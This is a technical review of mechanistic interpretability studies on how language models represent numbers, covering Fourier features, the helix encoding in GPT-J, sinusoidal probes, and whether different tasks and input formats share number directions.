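The errors are weaker evidence about operands than the probes are, because a model can represent its operands well and still go wrong when it turns the result into a token. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined the errors of GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters. Of its wrong numerical answers to two-digit additions, 45.7% were too low by ten and 27.9% were too high by ten. The answers that were too low by ten did not come mostly from problems that need a carry, as they should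 have if the model had failed to carry. Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that GPT-J probably goes wrong when it converts the result into scores for the answer tokens.

### Waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10

A Fourier transform describes a list of values as a sum of waves. For number tokens, the list can be the values of one entry of the embedding vector across the tokens 0 to 520. If the entry is high for even numbers and low for odd ones, the list contains a wave with period 2. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) applied the transform to every entry in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out, and similar ones stood out in models from other families.

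These periods all divide 10 evenly, as they would for any feature that depends only on a number's last digit. Such a feature repeats every ten numbers, so it is the sum of a constant and waves with periods of 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. The peaks therefore show that the embeddings contain a lot of information about the last digit, but they would also appear if a model had ten unrelated patterns for the ten digits. Researchers need further tests, such as the circular probes, to establish that the digits lie on a circle.

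Zhou and colleagues also looked for these waves in the answers. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on additions of numbers up to 260, which brought its accuracy to 99.74%, and then split the list of the model's scores for all possible answers into waves. For the problem 15 + 93, a wave with period 2 raised the scores of all even answers, and one with period 10 raised the scores of 8, 18, 28 and so on, including the correct answer, 108. Longer waves raised the scores of all numbers near 108. The sum of the five strongest waves was highest at 108.

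To measure what each kind of wave contributes, researchers removed either the long waves (periods above roughly 10) or the short ones from the outputs of the attention layers, the MLP layers or both.

| Layers changed | Accuracy without long waves | Accuracy without short waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The model's wrong answers fit the explanation well. Without long waves in the MLP layers, the model usually got the last digit right but missed by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100. Without short waves in the attention layers, it stayed within 6 of the correct answer but often got the last digit wrong. When the researchers kept only the wave with period 2, 99.6% of the model's answers were correctly odd or even. When they kept only the wave with period 520, more than 96% of answers were wrong, but they clustered around the correct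 one.

However, this experiment shows only that GPT-2 XL builds its answers from waves, because the filter removes the part of a layer's output that would directly add the chosen waves to the answer scores. The evidence that operands enter the model as waves comes from the embeddings, which the researchers described but did not alter in this test.

Zhou and colleagues expected models to use the same waves in other tasks because the embeddings already contain them. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL separately on multiplication, where it reached 74.6% accuracy, and found waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 3.3, 5 and 10 in its answer scores. This fits their expectation, but these periods would appear in any task where the last digit of the answer matters. Two tasks can also have waves with the same periods along different directions.

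### The helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the line and the waves in one formula. They first looked at GPT-J's activity after its first layer for the numbers 0 to 360 and found strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. For 0 to 99, the main direction of variation was also close to a straight line. They added a period of 100, partly because that wave was large and partly because people write numbers in base 10. They describe the vector for a number a as

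h(a) = C · B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

B(a) is a list of nine values calculated from the number a alone. The matrix C, which the researchers fit to the model's activity, has nine columns, each giving the direction along which the model stores one of these values. If the values described one circle and a line, the numbers would wind upwards like a spiral staircase. Because they describe four circles and a line, the researchers call the shape a generalized helix.

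The number 37, for example, has an angle of 360° × 37/T on a circle with period T, minus any full turns. For period 10, the formula gives 1,332°, which is three full turns plus an angle of 252°.

| Period | Angle | Cosine | Sine | Information about 37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | −1.000 | 0.000 | Odd |
| 5 | 144° | −0.809 | 0.588 | Remainder of 2 when divided by 5 |
| 10 | 252° | −0.309 | −0.951 | Last digit 7 |
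| 100 | 133.2° | −0.685 | 0.729 | A little over a third of the way from 0 to 100 |

So B(37) consists of the number 37 followed by the eight cosines and sines in the table.

The circle with period 10 gives the last digit. Each step of 1 is 36°, so an angle of 252° corresponds to a last digit of 252/36 = 7. The numbers 7, 17, 27, ..., 97 all lie at the same point, so this circle contains no information about the tens digit. Together, the circles with periods 2 and 5 also give the last digit, because 7 is the only digit that is odd and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5.

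The circle with period 100 gives the rough size. In principle 133.2° identifies 37 exactly, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart, so a small disturbance can confuse them. Suppose a later layer reads 140° on this circle, which corresponds to 38.9, and 245° on the circle with period 10, which corresponds to 6.8. Both readings are slightly off, but together they still give 37, because 6.8 rounds to a last digit of 7, and 37 is the number nearest to 38.9 that ends in 7.

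The example also shows why errors of exactly ten are so common. The numbers 37 and 47 have the same angles for periods 2, 5 and 10. They differ by 36° on the circle with period 100 and by ten units on the line. If a model loses some precision on that circle and the line, it will mix up 37 and 47 more easily than 37 and 38.

Levy and Geva's digit circles are nearly the same as these waves. Their units circle is identical to the circle with period 10. Their tens circle puts the 3 of 37 at 3 × 36° = 108°, while the circle with period 100 puts 37 at 133.2°. The 25.2° difference comes from the units digit, which moves a number further around the period-100 circle but doesn't change its position on the tens circle.

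The waves may also explain why Levy and Geva's edits often produced a digit one away from the intended one. Adding 5 to a last digit of 7 gives 2, which is even. Their edit turns the circle with period 10 by 180° but does not change the wave with period 2, so the altered vector represents a last digit near 2 but still encodes the number as odd. The nearest odd digits are 1 and 3, both one away from 2. Levy and Geva did not test this possible explanation.

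### Patching the helix into additions

A nine-term formula could fit the activity well without capturing what the model uses. To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a problem such as 62 + 14, replaced its vector at 62 with the fitted vector C · B(37), and measured how much the score of 51, the answer to 37 + 14, went up. They repeated the test at every layer, averaging over 100 pairs of problems.

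In the best layer, patching in the helix raised the score of the correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the entire real vector for the new operand. Three simpler replacements had smaller effects than the helix: the nine directions along which the real vectors vary most raised the score by 6.13, a polynomial in a with nine terms by only 3.09, and the circles without the line by 6.83. Since the circles alone did almost as well as the full helix, the line adds little to what GPT-J uses for addition.

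Several checks make an accidental fit unlikely. The helix still beat the nine main directions when the researchers fitted it on 80% of the numbers and patched in the other 20%. When they shuffled the numbers before fitting, the resulting helix had no effect. They also fitted the circle with period 100 using only numbers that do not end in 3, and the missing numbers fell roughly where they should. The vector for 93, for example, was between those for 89 and 95. Deleting the helix's directions from the activity at the operand hurt GPT-J's performance about as much as deleting the entire vector.

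Fits to the operands in Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results. Kantamneni and Tegmark also argue that models add by rotating these circles like the hands of a clock. The helix could describe the encoding correctly even if this account of the computation is wrong.

The formula covers only a limited range. In GPT-J, the position of numbers along the main direction of variation jumps at 100, so three-digit numbers seem to occupy a different region of the space. None of the four circles can distinguish 37 from 137, so only the line can separate them.

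### The same operand in six tasks

Kantamneni and Tegmark repeated the patching experiment in GPT-J with five other tasks. The table shows how much the real vector raised the correct answer's score and what percentage of that increase each replacement achieved, always in the best layer.

| Task | Effect of real vector | Helix | Circles only | Nine main directions | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
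| a + b | 8.34 | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| x in x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

The helix has an effect in every task, but the researchers fitted a new helix for each one. The nine values in B(a) stayed the same, while the matrix C, which contains the directions, could change. The result alone can therefore establish that the tasks share a geometry, but not that they use the same directions.

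Another problem is that in five of the six tasks, the prompt gives "Output ONLY a number." and then a, and specifies the task only afterwards. The model's activity at a is therefore identical in these five tasks, whatever the model has learned. In the equation task, "x-" comes before the number, so the directions could differ, but the new fit would hide the difference.

The table is more useful for comparing what different computations use from the same vector. The helix recovers 86% of the real vector's effect in addition and 95% in subtraction, but only 66% in multiplication by 1.5. The nine main directions recover more than the helix in multiplication and division, so these computations must use something in the vector that the helix formula leaves out. The polynomial, which can represent size but not the last digit, matches the helix in division and comes close to it in multiplication.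 That makes sense for division by 5, where the rough size of a is often enough to find the answer.

The result for a modulo 2 is weak evidence about how the model does modular arithmetic. A polynomial with nine terms can't alternate between odd and even for a hundred numbers, so it can't encode whether a is odd. Yet patching in the polynomial fit had 90% of the effect of patching in the real vector. The measure records only the score of the correct answer, and a patch could increase that score by erasing the old operand or by making both 0 and 1 more likely. The paper concludes that GPT-J uses a helix for addition and that other tasks may depend on additional structure.

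### Why a good line still gives wrong numbers

The helix may explain why linear value probes correlate well with a number but rarely recover it exactly. These probes use the part of the encoding that changes gradually with the number's size. They do not use the circles, which contain most of the information about the last digit. For the numbers 0 to 99, predictions with an R² of 0.997 are still off by about 1.6 on average, which is more than the gap between consecutive numbers.

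Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether a line could be used for addition. They fitted one to GPT-J's vectors for 0 to 99, with an R² of 0.997, then added the positions of two numbers and checked whether the sum was closest to the position of the right answer. For answers below 100, it was closest less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time. Circles tolerate more noise than a line does. On the circle for the last digit, neighbouring digits are 36° apart, so a reading can be off by almost 18° and still give the right digit.

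In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) designed a probe based on the waves. They applied it to the input embeddings, before any layer had processed them, in models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families with 1 to 72 billion parameters. These models all have a separate token for every integer from 0 to 999.

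The probe gives each candidate integer i a score:

score(i) = (W_out s_i) · (W_in x)

Here x is the embedding of the unknown number, and s_i is a fixed list of sines and cosines of i at many frequencies. The two trained matrices map x and s_i into a common 100-dimensional space, and the probe picks the integer i with the highest score. To test the probe on 42, the researchers leave 42 out of the training data. The probe can find the right answer only if the embedding of 42 follows the same pattern as those of the other numbers. It must choose among all the numbers, including those used in training.

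The researchers compared this sinusoidal probe with one for the number's value, one for its logarithm, and one that used binary digits in place of sines and cosines. The sinusoidal probe was the most accurate and recovered nearly every number in almost all the models. The probes got nothing right on random vectors or on embeddings shuffled among the numbers, so they were not powerful enough to give correct answers without a pattern in the embeddings.

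Kadlčík and colleagues present this as contradicting the claim that models encode numbers linearly. The disagreement is partly about what "linear" means. Their probe also starts with weighted sums of the embedding's entries, so the sines and cosines can be read linearly. They reject the idea that the value itself increases steadily along a line precisely enough to identify the number. Zhu and colleagues also studied different cases, probing numbers of up to ten digits in models that split them into several tokens. But when Kadlčík and colleagues tried value probes and wave probes on the same embeddings, the wave probes were clearly better.

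The researchers also tested whether badly encoded numbers cause mistakes. In Llama 3 1B, the probe failed on only four tokens: 0, 4, 977 and 999. They kept the probe fixed and adjusted these four embeddings until it decoded them correctly. In problems involving those numbers, the error rate fell from 17.6% to 13.0% for addition and from 8.5% to 7.7% for multiplication. This small experiment suggests that later layers work better when an embedding follows the common pattern. The same repair helped both operations, which fits the idea of a common encoding, although both operations use the same embedding table by design.

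Their wider analysis of errors is less convincing. The probe could not read at least one of the numbers involved in 41% of OLMo 2 13B's wrong additions, against 8% of Llama 3 8B's. They take this as a sign that the quality of the encoding affects arithmetic. But this share tends to be higher in models where the probe fails on more numbers, and those models will also have more correct additions involving such numbers. Without the share among correct additions, the figures can't show that unreadable numbers cause errors.

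### A model that adds well without the pattern

OLMo 2 32B's number embeddings do not form the wave-like pattern found in the other models, and the sinusoidal probe performs poorly on them. Yet the model got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong, with operands and answers below 1,000. The smaller OLMo 2 13B, which does have the pattern, got 0.21% and 0.17% wrong.

A model can therefore do accurate arithmetic without sinusoidal input embeddings, though it might still use sinusoidal features after the embedding layer. In GPT-J, patching in the fitted helix became much more effective after the first layer, so early layers can contribute a good deal to the encoding. OLMo 2 32B could build its circles in those layers or use a different encoding, and a probe of the embeddings can't show which. Gemma 4 does have sinusoidal features, but the Fourier directions have only a weak causal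 role.

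## Whether different tasks use the same encoding

Kantamneni and Tegmark could replace an operand's encoding with a helix in six tasks, but they fitted new directions for each task, so their experiment could not show whether the tasks share directions. A better test reads the encoding where the model already has information about the task, and it distinguishes shared directions from a shared arrangement of numbers. Researchers have since compared number encodings across sentences, arithmetic prompts and images. Their results suggest that tasks widely share the arrangement, while the directions match in some cases and only partly in others.

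### The same arrangement in different sentences

Hu and colleagues compared the numbers 1 to 9 in eleven kinds of sentence. One kind is about counting, and two are about comparison, such as "A number bigger than two is three." Four involve addition or multiplication, with the number as an operand or as the result. The other four are about the next number, the previous number, odd and even numbers, and primes. The researchers ran the sentences through BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Math, a version of Qwen2.5 with extra training on mathematical text. They saved each model's activity at the number's token, three quarters of the way through the layers. This gave 45 vectors for each kind of sentence, from nine numbers in five sentences each.

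To compare geometry, the researchers used one average vector per number and calculated the Procrustes disparity, the mismatch left after the best fit. The disparity averaged about 0.010, but rose to between 0.077 and 0.273 when they shuffled which vector belonged to which number.

In most kinds of sentence, the vectors for two numbers were also less similar the further apart the numbers were. People show a related pattern, comparing 1 with 9 faster than 1 with 2. But the geometry was not the same in every kind of sentence. People also compare 1 with 2 faster than 8 with 9, and Qwen2.5-Math had an equivalent pattern in sentences about bigger and next numbers, but not in those about smaller and previous numbers.

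The directions matched much less well. In Qwen2.5-Math, the main directions of variation in one kind of sentence usually captured less than 20% of the variation in another. Sentences about next and previous numbers had the highest overlap, at 36% to 42%. But canonical correlations, which allow for any linear map between two tasks, were typically between 0.80 and 0.90, though they were lower for odd and even numbers and for primes. Hu and colleagues conclude that the model keeps tasks in separate subspaces to prevent interference, and that linear maps largely connect these subspaces.

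The overlap figures may exaggerate the separation between tasks because they come from all 45 vectors, which vary with the wording of the five sentences as well as with the number. If wording accounts for 80% of the variation and the number for 20%, two tasks with different wordings could have an overlap of only about 0.2 even when the model encodes numbers along exactly the same directions in both. An overlap of 0.2 is also much larger than chance would produce, since 20 random directions in a space with several thousand dimensions would capture less than 1% of evenly spread variation.

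### How much nine numbers can show

A rotation has a lot of freedom when it aligns only nine points. If all nine vectors were equally far apart, shuffling the labels would not change any distance, so a rotation or reflection could always undo the shuffle. The disparity would be zero for both the true and the shuffled labels. The large gap that Hu and colleagues found between the two disparities therefore shows that the distances are unequal and follow a similar pattern in different tasks.

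The canonical correlations are harder to interpret. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proved that measures of this type fail when there are too few data points. Take n vectors from one task as the rows of X and n from another as the rows of Y. If both sets are linearly independent, which is only possible with at least n dimensions, there is always an invertible matrix A such that

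XA = Y

Nine average vectors with thousands of entries will almost always be linearly independent. When they are, a measure that ignores invertible linear maps must give X and Y the same score, whatever they represent. Plain canonical correlation analysis would therefore find a perfect match between any two tasks.

Hu and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using all 45 vectors and first reducing them to their main components. Even so, *Finding the needle in high-dimensional haystack* (2018), a tutorial on the method, warns that correlations tend to rise with the number of variables. For unrelated random vectors, the average squared correlation would be k/44, where k is the number of components for each task and 44 is one less than the number of vectors.

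| Components kept | Typical correlation between unrelated vectors |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 0.83 |

The researchers kept the number of components needed, on average, to explain 95% of the variation, but they do not report that number. Correlations of 0.80 to 0.90 would be impressive with 10 components but close to chance with 30. A shuffled baseline would show whether the correlations are above chance, but the researchers report one only for the Procrustes disparity.

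The study also tests only the numbers 1 to 9, which limits what it can show about a shared encoding. No two of these numbers have the same last digit, so the experiment cannot show whether tasks share a circle that puts 7, 17 and 27 at the same point. On the circle with period 100, they cover less than a tenth of a turn, which is nearly a straight line. The study therefore provides evidence about how tasks encode the order of small numbers, but little evidence about the base-10 structure that makes exact arithmetic possible.

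### Reading about a task and doing it

The models may not have performed the tasks at all. A left-to-right model reading "The number after two is three" has to work out the answer at the word "is". Hu and colleagues recorded its activity at "three", when the answer was already in the input and the model only had to predict what follows. BERT, which reads in both directions, also had the answer in its input. Sentences where the number is an operand, such as "The product of 1 and 3 is 3", are a better test because the model needs the operand's value to predict the product.

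Part of the common geometry could have simple causes. The digit 3 starts with the same embedding in every sentence, so traces of the embeddings' arrangement may survive in all of them. In several kinds of sentence, another number changes along with the one under study. In the sentence about next numbers, for example, "two" comes before "three", and "three" would come before "four". Attention can copy information about the earlier number to the later position, and this alone could put the vectors in order of size.

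Hu and colleagues did not intervene on the models' activity, so their results concern how models represent numbers they read. These results are good evidence of shared geometry for small numbers, and weaker evidence that models need a separate set of directions for each task.

### A probe that works in text and in arithmetic

A more direct way to look for shared directions is to train a probe on numbers in one context and use it unchanged in another. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, did this with a new probe they call param-sin. It gives every integer i from 0 to 999 a score and picks the highest:

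score(i) = Σⱼ aⱼ sin(fⱼ i + φⱼ) zⱼ, where z = W_in x

Here x is the model's activity at the number, and the trained matrix W_in turns it into a list of features z. In param-sin, each feature's pattern has to be a single wave, and training also sets that wave's amplitude a, frequency f and phase φ. The earlier probe by Kadlčík and colleagues combined fixed waves through a second trained matrix, so its patterns did not have to be single waves.

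A simplified case shows how such a probe finds 37 among the numbers 0 to 99. Suppose W_in extracts the sine and cosine of 37 for periods 10 and 100, and the four matching waves have equal amplitudes. The score then simplifies to

score(i) = cos(2π(i − 37)/10) + cos(2π(i − 37)/100)

| Candidate | Period 10 | Period 100 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 38 | 0.809 | 0.998 | 1.807 |
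| 42 | −1.000 | 0.951 | −0.049 |
| 47 | 1.000 | 0.809 | 1.809 |

The researchers trained probes on numbers in about 700,000 contexts from recipes, legal documents, medical codes and mathematical problems. They tested the probes on numbers that did not occur in the training data. In six models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 families, the probes recovered more than 90% of these numbers in most layers. Nearly all the results below 80% came from the first or last layer, where the information about a number is spread over many more features.

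Probes also transferred between layers. In the Llama model with 1 billion parameters, a probe trained on one layer worked well on nearby and distant layers, again except for the first and last. When the researchers trained a probe on all layers but one, it recovered close to 100% of numbers from the omitted layer, for intermediate layers in all six models. Components in different layers could therefore reuse an encoding by reading a number along the same directions. But probes would also transfer if later layers left the number's encoding unchanged, since everything in the residual stream stays there until a layer overwrites it. Štefánik and colleagues attribute the consistency mainly to the residual stream.

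In the experiment most relevant to comparing tasks, researchers trained two sets of probes on Llama 3.2 1B, one using numbers in natural text and the other using artificial arithmetic prompts, then tested both sets in both settings. The probes trained on natural text worked on the arithmetic prompts, but those trained on arithmetic prompts did not work on natural text.

A simpler explanation for this asymmetry than a separate arithmetic encoding is that the two settings may share a direction that only the probe trained on text finds. Suppose the model represents the number n as (n, n) in arithmetic prompts and as (n, c) in text, where c depends on the topic. A probe trained on arithmetic can average the two entries. This always gives n in arithmetic, but in text it gives (n + c)/2, which is usually wrong. A probe trained on text has to learn to ignore the second entry and read only the first,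 which also works in arithmetic.

The successful transfer is therefore the more informative result, since it shows that some directions encode the number in both settings. Like the probe trained on text, the model's later layers were exposed to numbers in many kinds of contexts during training. If they learned a way to decode numbers that works in every context, they would have to rely on directions like these. The experiment does not show that they do, because the researchers did not alter these directions at the input numbers to see whether the answers changed.

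There are other reasons for caution. Based on the dataset sizes in the paper, more than four fifths of the natural contexts come from collections of mathematical and numerical reasoning problems. If the training sample had a similar mix, the text probes were trained on many numbers in calculations, so their success on arithmetic prompts is less surprising. The paper shows this comparison for only one small model. The probes also read each number at its own token, which has the same embedding in both settings, so they may partly be detecting the token's identity.

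A probe can transfer between tasks despite the low overlap that Hu and colleagues found. Subspace overlap measures the share of all the variation in the vectors that the tasks have in common, whereas a probe needs only a few directions that reliably identify the number. If 10% of the variation lies along shared directions that identify the number clearly, the overlap will be low and the probe will still transfer.

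### Lengths that the text states or implies

Models can also use the same directions for a number stated in the text and a quantity they infer. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, studied how Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct keeps track of length. In one type of prompt, the model has to write a sentence with a stated number of words, such as 10. In two others, it reads several random strings or DNA sequences of equal length and has to infer the length of the next one.

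The researchers examined three attention heads, which are separate units within an attention layer, that track how close the text is to its target length. Each head compares a vector from the current position, the query, with a vector from an earlier position, the key, and the result determines how much it reads from that earlier position. The three heads use the same keys, which come from a fixed linear map of the residual stream, so if the keys are similar in two tasks, the heads receive the length in a similar form.

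The researchers matched each length in one type of prompt to the length in another type with the most similar key, without fitting a rotation. The matching lengths fell close to a straight line, with r² between 0.93 and 0.97, so the tasks appear to share the directions that these heads can detect.

The tasks may share an encoding of how much text is left to write rather than a general encoding of number. The method allows for a conversion factor between units, so a length in characters can match a different number of words. When the researchers swapped lengths between prompts with random strings, the model ended its next string at about the donor's length. But they did not copy a length from one type of prompt into another, so the evidence that tasks share an encoding comes from similarity rather than intervention.

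### Swapping results between operations and formats

Juan and colleagues tested whether directions learned in one task can control another. They gave Gemma4-12B-it addition and subtraction problems, each as both text and an image, which made four conditions. All operands and results were between 0 and 99, which allows 5,050 problems for each operation. The researchers kept the problems that the model solved in both formats.

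In each condition, they used distributed alignment search to find a 22-dimensional causal subspace at layer 43 of 48, at the last position before the answer. When they swapped activity within the subspace between two problems from the same condition, Gemma wrote the complete intended answer in 83% of cases for text addition, 86% for text subtraction, 75% for image addition and 69% for image subtraction.

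Then they reused the subspace from condition A, unchanged, for swaps within condition B. Because swaps are harder in some conditions than in others, they converted the accuracy into a recovery score:

recovery = (accuracy with A's subspace − accuracy with a random subspace) / (accuracy with B's subspace − accuracy with a random subspace)

For example, if the accuracies were 62% with A's subspace, 82% with B's and 2% with a random one, the recovery would be (62 − 2)/(82 − 2), or 75%. The table shows the average results and those of a second experiment, which fitted a scaled rotation between the conditions.

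| What differs between A and B | Direct reuse | Fitted scaled rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | 77.3% | 82.8% |
| Format | 53.2% | 91.4% |
| Both | about 38% | 80.7% |

Addition and subtraction in the same format clearly share much of the subspace that controls the answer. The small gain in the first row may not mean much, because the two figures come from different samples of problem pairs. Text and images share less. Across all pairs with different formats, subspaces from images recovered 57.7% of the effect in text, but subspaces from text recovered only 33.4% of the effect in images.

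In the scaled rotation test, Juan and colleagues took the change between two numbers in condition A, rotated and rescaled it, and applied it within condition B's own subspace. The experiment shows that the two conditions arrange numbers alike, but it does not test direct reuse. It also does not correct the mismatch between the conditions' directions, because it uses directions the researchers had already learned in B.

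This match is much stronger evidence of shared geometry than a match between nine numbers. The rotation has to fit results from 0 to 99 in only 22 dimensions, so it cannot line up arbitrary arrangements. The researchers also tested it on problems they had not used for fitting. When only the format changed, a rotation without rescaling recovered 71.8%, and an unrestricted linear map recovered 96.3%. The arrangement for images is therefore close to a rotated copy of the one for text, at about 65% of its size.

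The control that rescaled without a rotation recovered only 0.6%, but this doesn't show that the conditions use completely different directions. The search assigns the 22 coordinates in each subspace arbitrarily, so two searches could find the same subspace but orient its coordinates differently, and transfer without a rotation would then fail too. The evidence that the directions differ comes from direct reuse.

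The researchers could also combine the maps. They went from text addition to image subtraction by applying one map for the change of format and another for the change of operation. These two steps recovered 79.9% of the effect on average, almost as much as a single map fitted for the whole change. All four conditions therefore seem to have the same arrangement in different orientations.

### A late measurement, on the result

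By layer 43, at the last position, Gemma has computed the result and is about to output it. The subspaces control that result but do not show how Gemma encodes the operands, so they are only indirect evidence about the claim that models encode operands once and reuse the encoding. Gemma could encode 35 differently in 17 + 35 and 91 − 35 and still convert both results to a common encoding, or it could encode the operands the same way and the results differently.

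Testing the operands would require the same kind of swap at the 35 itself. Juan and colleagues chose the last position partly because it is the only one with the same role in text and images. That makes sense for comparing formats, but comparing operations in text alone would not require using the last position.

Because the subspace sits late in the model, some sharing also follows from the model's design, since all four conditions write digits through the same output layer. In one control, the researchers applied the subspace from text addition to prompts that ask the model to repeat a single digit. This produced the intended digit in 48.9% of cases when they scored only that digit, but in 1.5% when they required the complete output to be correct. Part of what transfers between addition and subtraction may therefore be control over digit output. This control cannot be the only factor, because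 text and images also share the output layer, yet direct reuse between them was much weaker. Juan and colleagues also found that the geometry persists in directions that the output layer cannot read, so the shared arrangement does not come only from the digits.

Addition and subtraction are also an easy test of reuse because they are so closely related. Juan and colleagues left multiplication out of the main comparison because control over its result was weaker and spread over more layers. In a separate analysis, the subspaces for addition and subtraction had an overlap of 0.45 (on a scale from 0 to 1), while those for multiplication formed a separate group. The high figure for direct reuse may therefore not be typical of arithmetic, and it comes from a single model. The researchers found a similar common geometry in Ministral-3-14B but report no results for direct reuse there.

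### Similar waves without shared directions

Two tasks that both contain waves with the same periods don't necessarily share an encoding. Juan and colleagues show why by comparing Gemma4-12B-it with Llama-3.1-8B. In each model, they ranked the directions of the causal subspace by how well each matched the Fourier features of the result, then swapped activity along the 11 that matched best.

| Model | Size of causal subspace | Share of full effect from the 11 most Fourier-aligned directions |
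|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 84% |
| Gemma4-12B-it | 22 | 23% |

The other 11 directions in Gemma recovered only about 7%, so neither half had much effect without the other. This can happen because the score counts only complete answers. Swapping only half of the relevant activity can leave the model with conflicting information, and the answer then counts as wrong.

"Most Fourier-aligned" is also a relative description. The average squared cosine between these directions and the Fourier features was 13.1% in Llama and 2.6% in Gemma, where 100% would be a perfect match. Gemma's low score therefore partly reflects how weakly its causal subspace aligns with the Fourier features. A more direct test supports this. When the researchers edited the Fourier features themselves, the intended number became the top prediction in 52% of cases in Llama but only about 5% in Gemma, which is close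 to chance. The two models also split numbers into tokens differently, and the comparison cannot show whether this causes the difference.

In Gemma, waves appear for both text and images, but along almost unrelated directions. For addition, the overlap between the two formats averaged 0.0076 and reached at most 0.093. The waves for addition and subtraction in text also matched only weakly, even though the causal subspaces of the two operations are largely interchangeable. So waves with the same periods can lie along different directions, and two tasks may share much of the activity that controls the answer even if their waves match poorly.

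### Shared directions or only shared geometry

The findings differ both in what they show tasks to share and in how they show it.

| Comparison | Method | What the tasks share |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers 1 to 9 in different sentences (Hu and colleagues) | Similarity measures | Geometry |
| Natural text and arithmetic prompts (Štefánik and colleagues) | Probe used unchanged | Some directions |
| Stated and inferred lengths (Dunefsky and colleagues) | Similarity of attention keys | Directions, as read by three heads |
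| Results of addition and subtraction (Juan and colleagues) | Subspace used unchanged | Many directions |
| Results from text and images (Juan and colleagues) | Unchanged subspace, then fitted rotation | Geometry, and some directions |

The helix in GPT-J is also evidence for shared geometry. Among the comparisons in the table, the probe from natural text is the best evidence that models encode input numbers along common directions, but it does not show that models use those directions. Juan and colleagues show that models use common directions for results, after the computation is over. Experiments in which probes trained on addition steer answers about months and weekdays come closer to testing whether the computation itself uses a common encoding.

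## Longer numbers, number words, and quantities with units

Most of the experiments so far compared the same digits in different tasks. But people write the same value in many ways, such as 570, 5.7 × 10² or "five hundred and seventy", and a length of 570 m is also 0.57 km. If a model had one encoding for all of these, the layers that calculate and compare could work the same way for every written form. Models seem to recover a number's size from many written forms, but the form often affects their answers.

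### Numbers of several tokens

When a number is a single token, its embedding can already contain the whole value, but the model has to combine information from several tokens to represent a longer number. Llama 3 splits 31,458 into the tokens 314 and 58, so attention has to bring information about the 314 to the position of the 58, and some layer has to combine the two parts into the full value.

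Štefánik and colleagues measured how much of a long number could be recovered from a model's activity at the number's last token. They replaced the numbers in recent BBC articles with new ones of two to six tokens and applied their sine-wave probes to a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The probes recovered the second-to-last token from activity at the last token in 99% of cases. Accuracy fell steeply for numbers of more than three tokens (a billion and above), and it was close to zero for the token five positions before the last.

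Each probe returns one number, so reading both 314 and 58 from the same vector takes two probes, and the two parts must lie along at least partly different directions. The result concerns the parts rather than the whole value, since a vector can contain 314 and 58 without containing 31,458. The model could still keep track of long numbers despite the steep fall, because later positions can attend to each part directly, as Mistral 7B seemed to do with single digits in the patching experiment by Zhu and colleagues.

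A general-purpose method called Tuned Lens gave a much lower estimate. It fits a linear map for each layer so that the model's output layer can convert that layer's activity into scores for possible tokens. With this method, Štefánik and colleagues could recover earlier parts of a number from at most two tokens back, with only 50% accuracy, but they could detect some ordinary words from five tokens back. Taken alone, these results would suggest that the model keeps earlier words but drops earlier parts of numbers.

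Štefánik and colleagues attribute the low figure to the tool, which does not use the wave pattern in number encodings. Tuned Lens is also designed to show which token the model will predict next, so it may miss information that the model stores for other purposes. The result for ordinary words still suggests that models carry earlier tokens forward in general, rather than as a special step for numbers.

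### Scientific notation

The size of a number in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10², depends mostly on the exponent, which comes last. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*. One number in each pair was in scientific notation, and the other was an ordinary integer or decimal with two to nine digits before any decimal point. They also trained linear probes on seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to predict each number's base-2 logarithm from the activity at its last token.

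In Mistral 7B, a probe trained on both notations had a median error of 2.3% and an R² above 0.998. As in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the order of magnitude alone would give an R² of about 0.99, so the model's activity contains more information about the number than its order of magnitude.

This result suggests a common encoding but can't establish one, because the probe was trained on both notations together. A probe that adds the two entries would also work in the earlier example of a model that stores a value as (n, 0) in one setting and (0, n) in another, although the encodings differ. Transfer between notations is a better test, and it was poor. The probe for ordinary numbers had an R² of only 0.56 on scientific notation, and the probe for scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on ordinary numbers. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that the probes had adapted too closely to one kind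 of data. That is plausible, because probes trained on arithmetic prompts also failed on natural text in the earlier experiment by Štefánik and colleagues. The two notations may therefore share some directions that these probes did not isolate.

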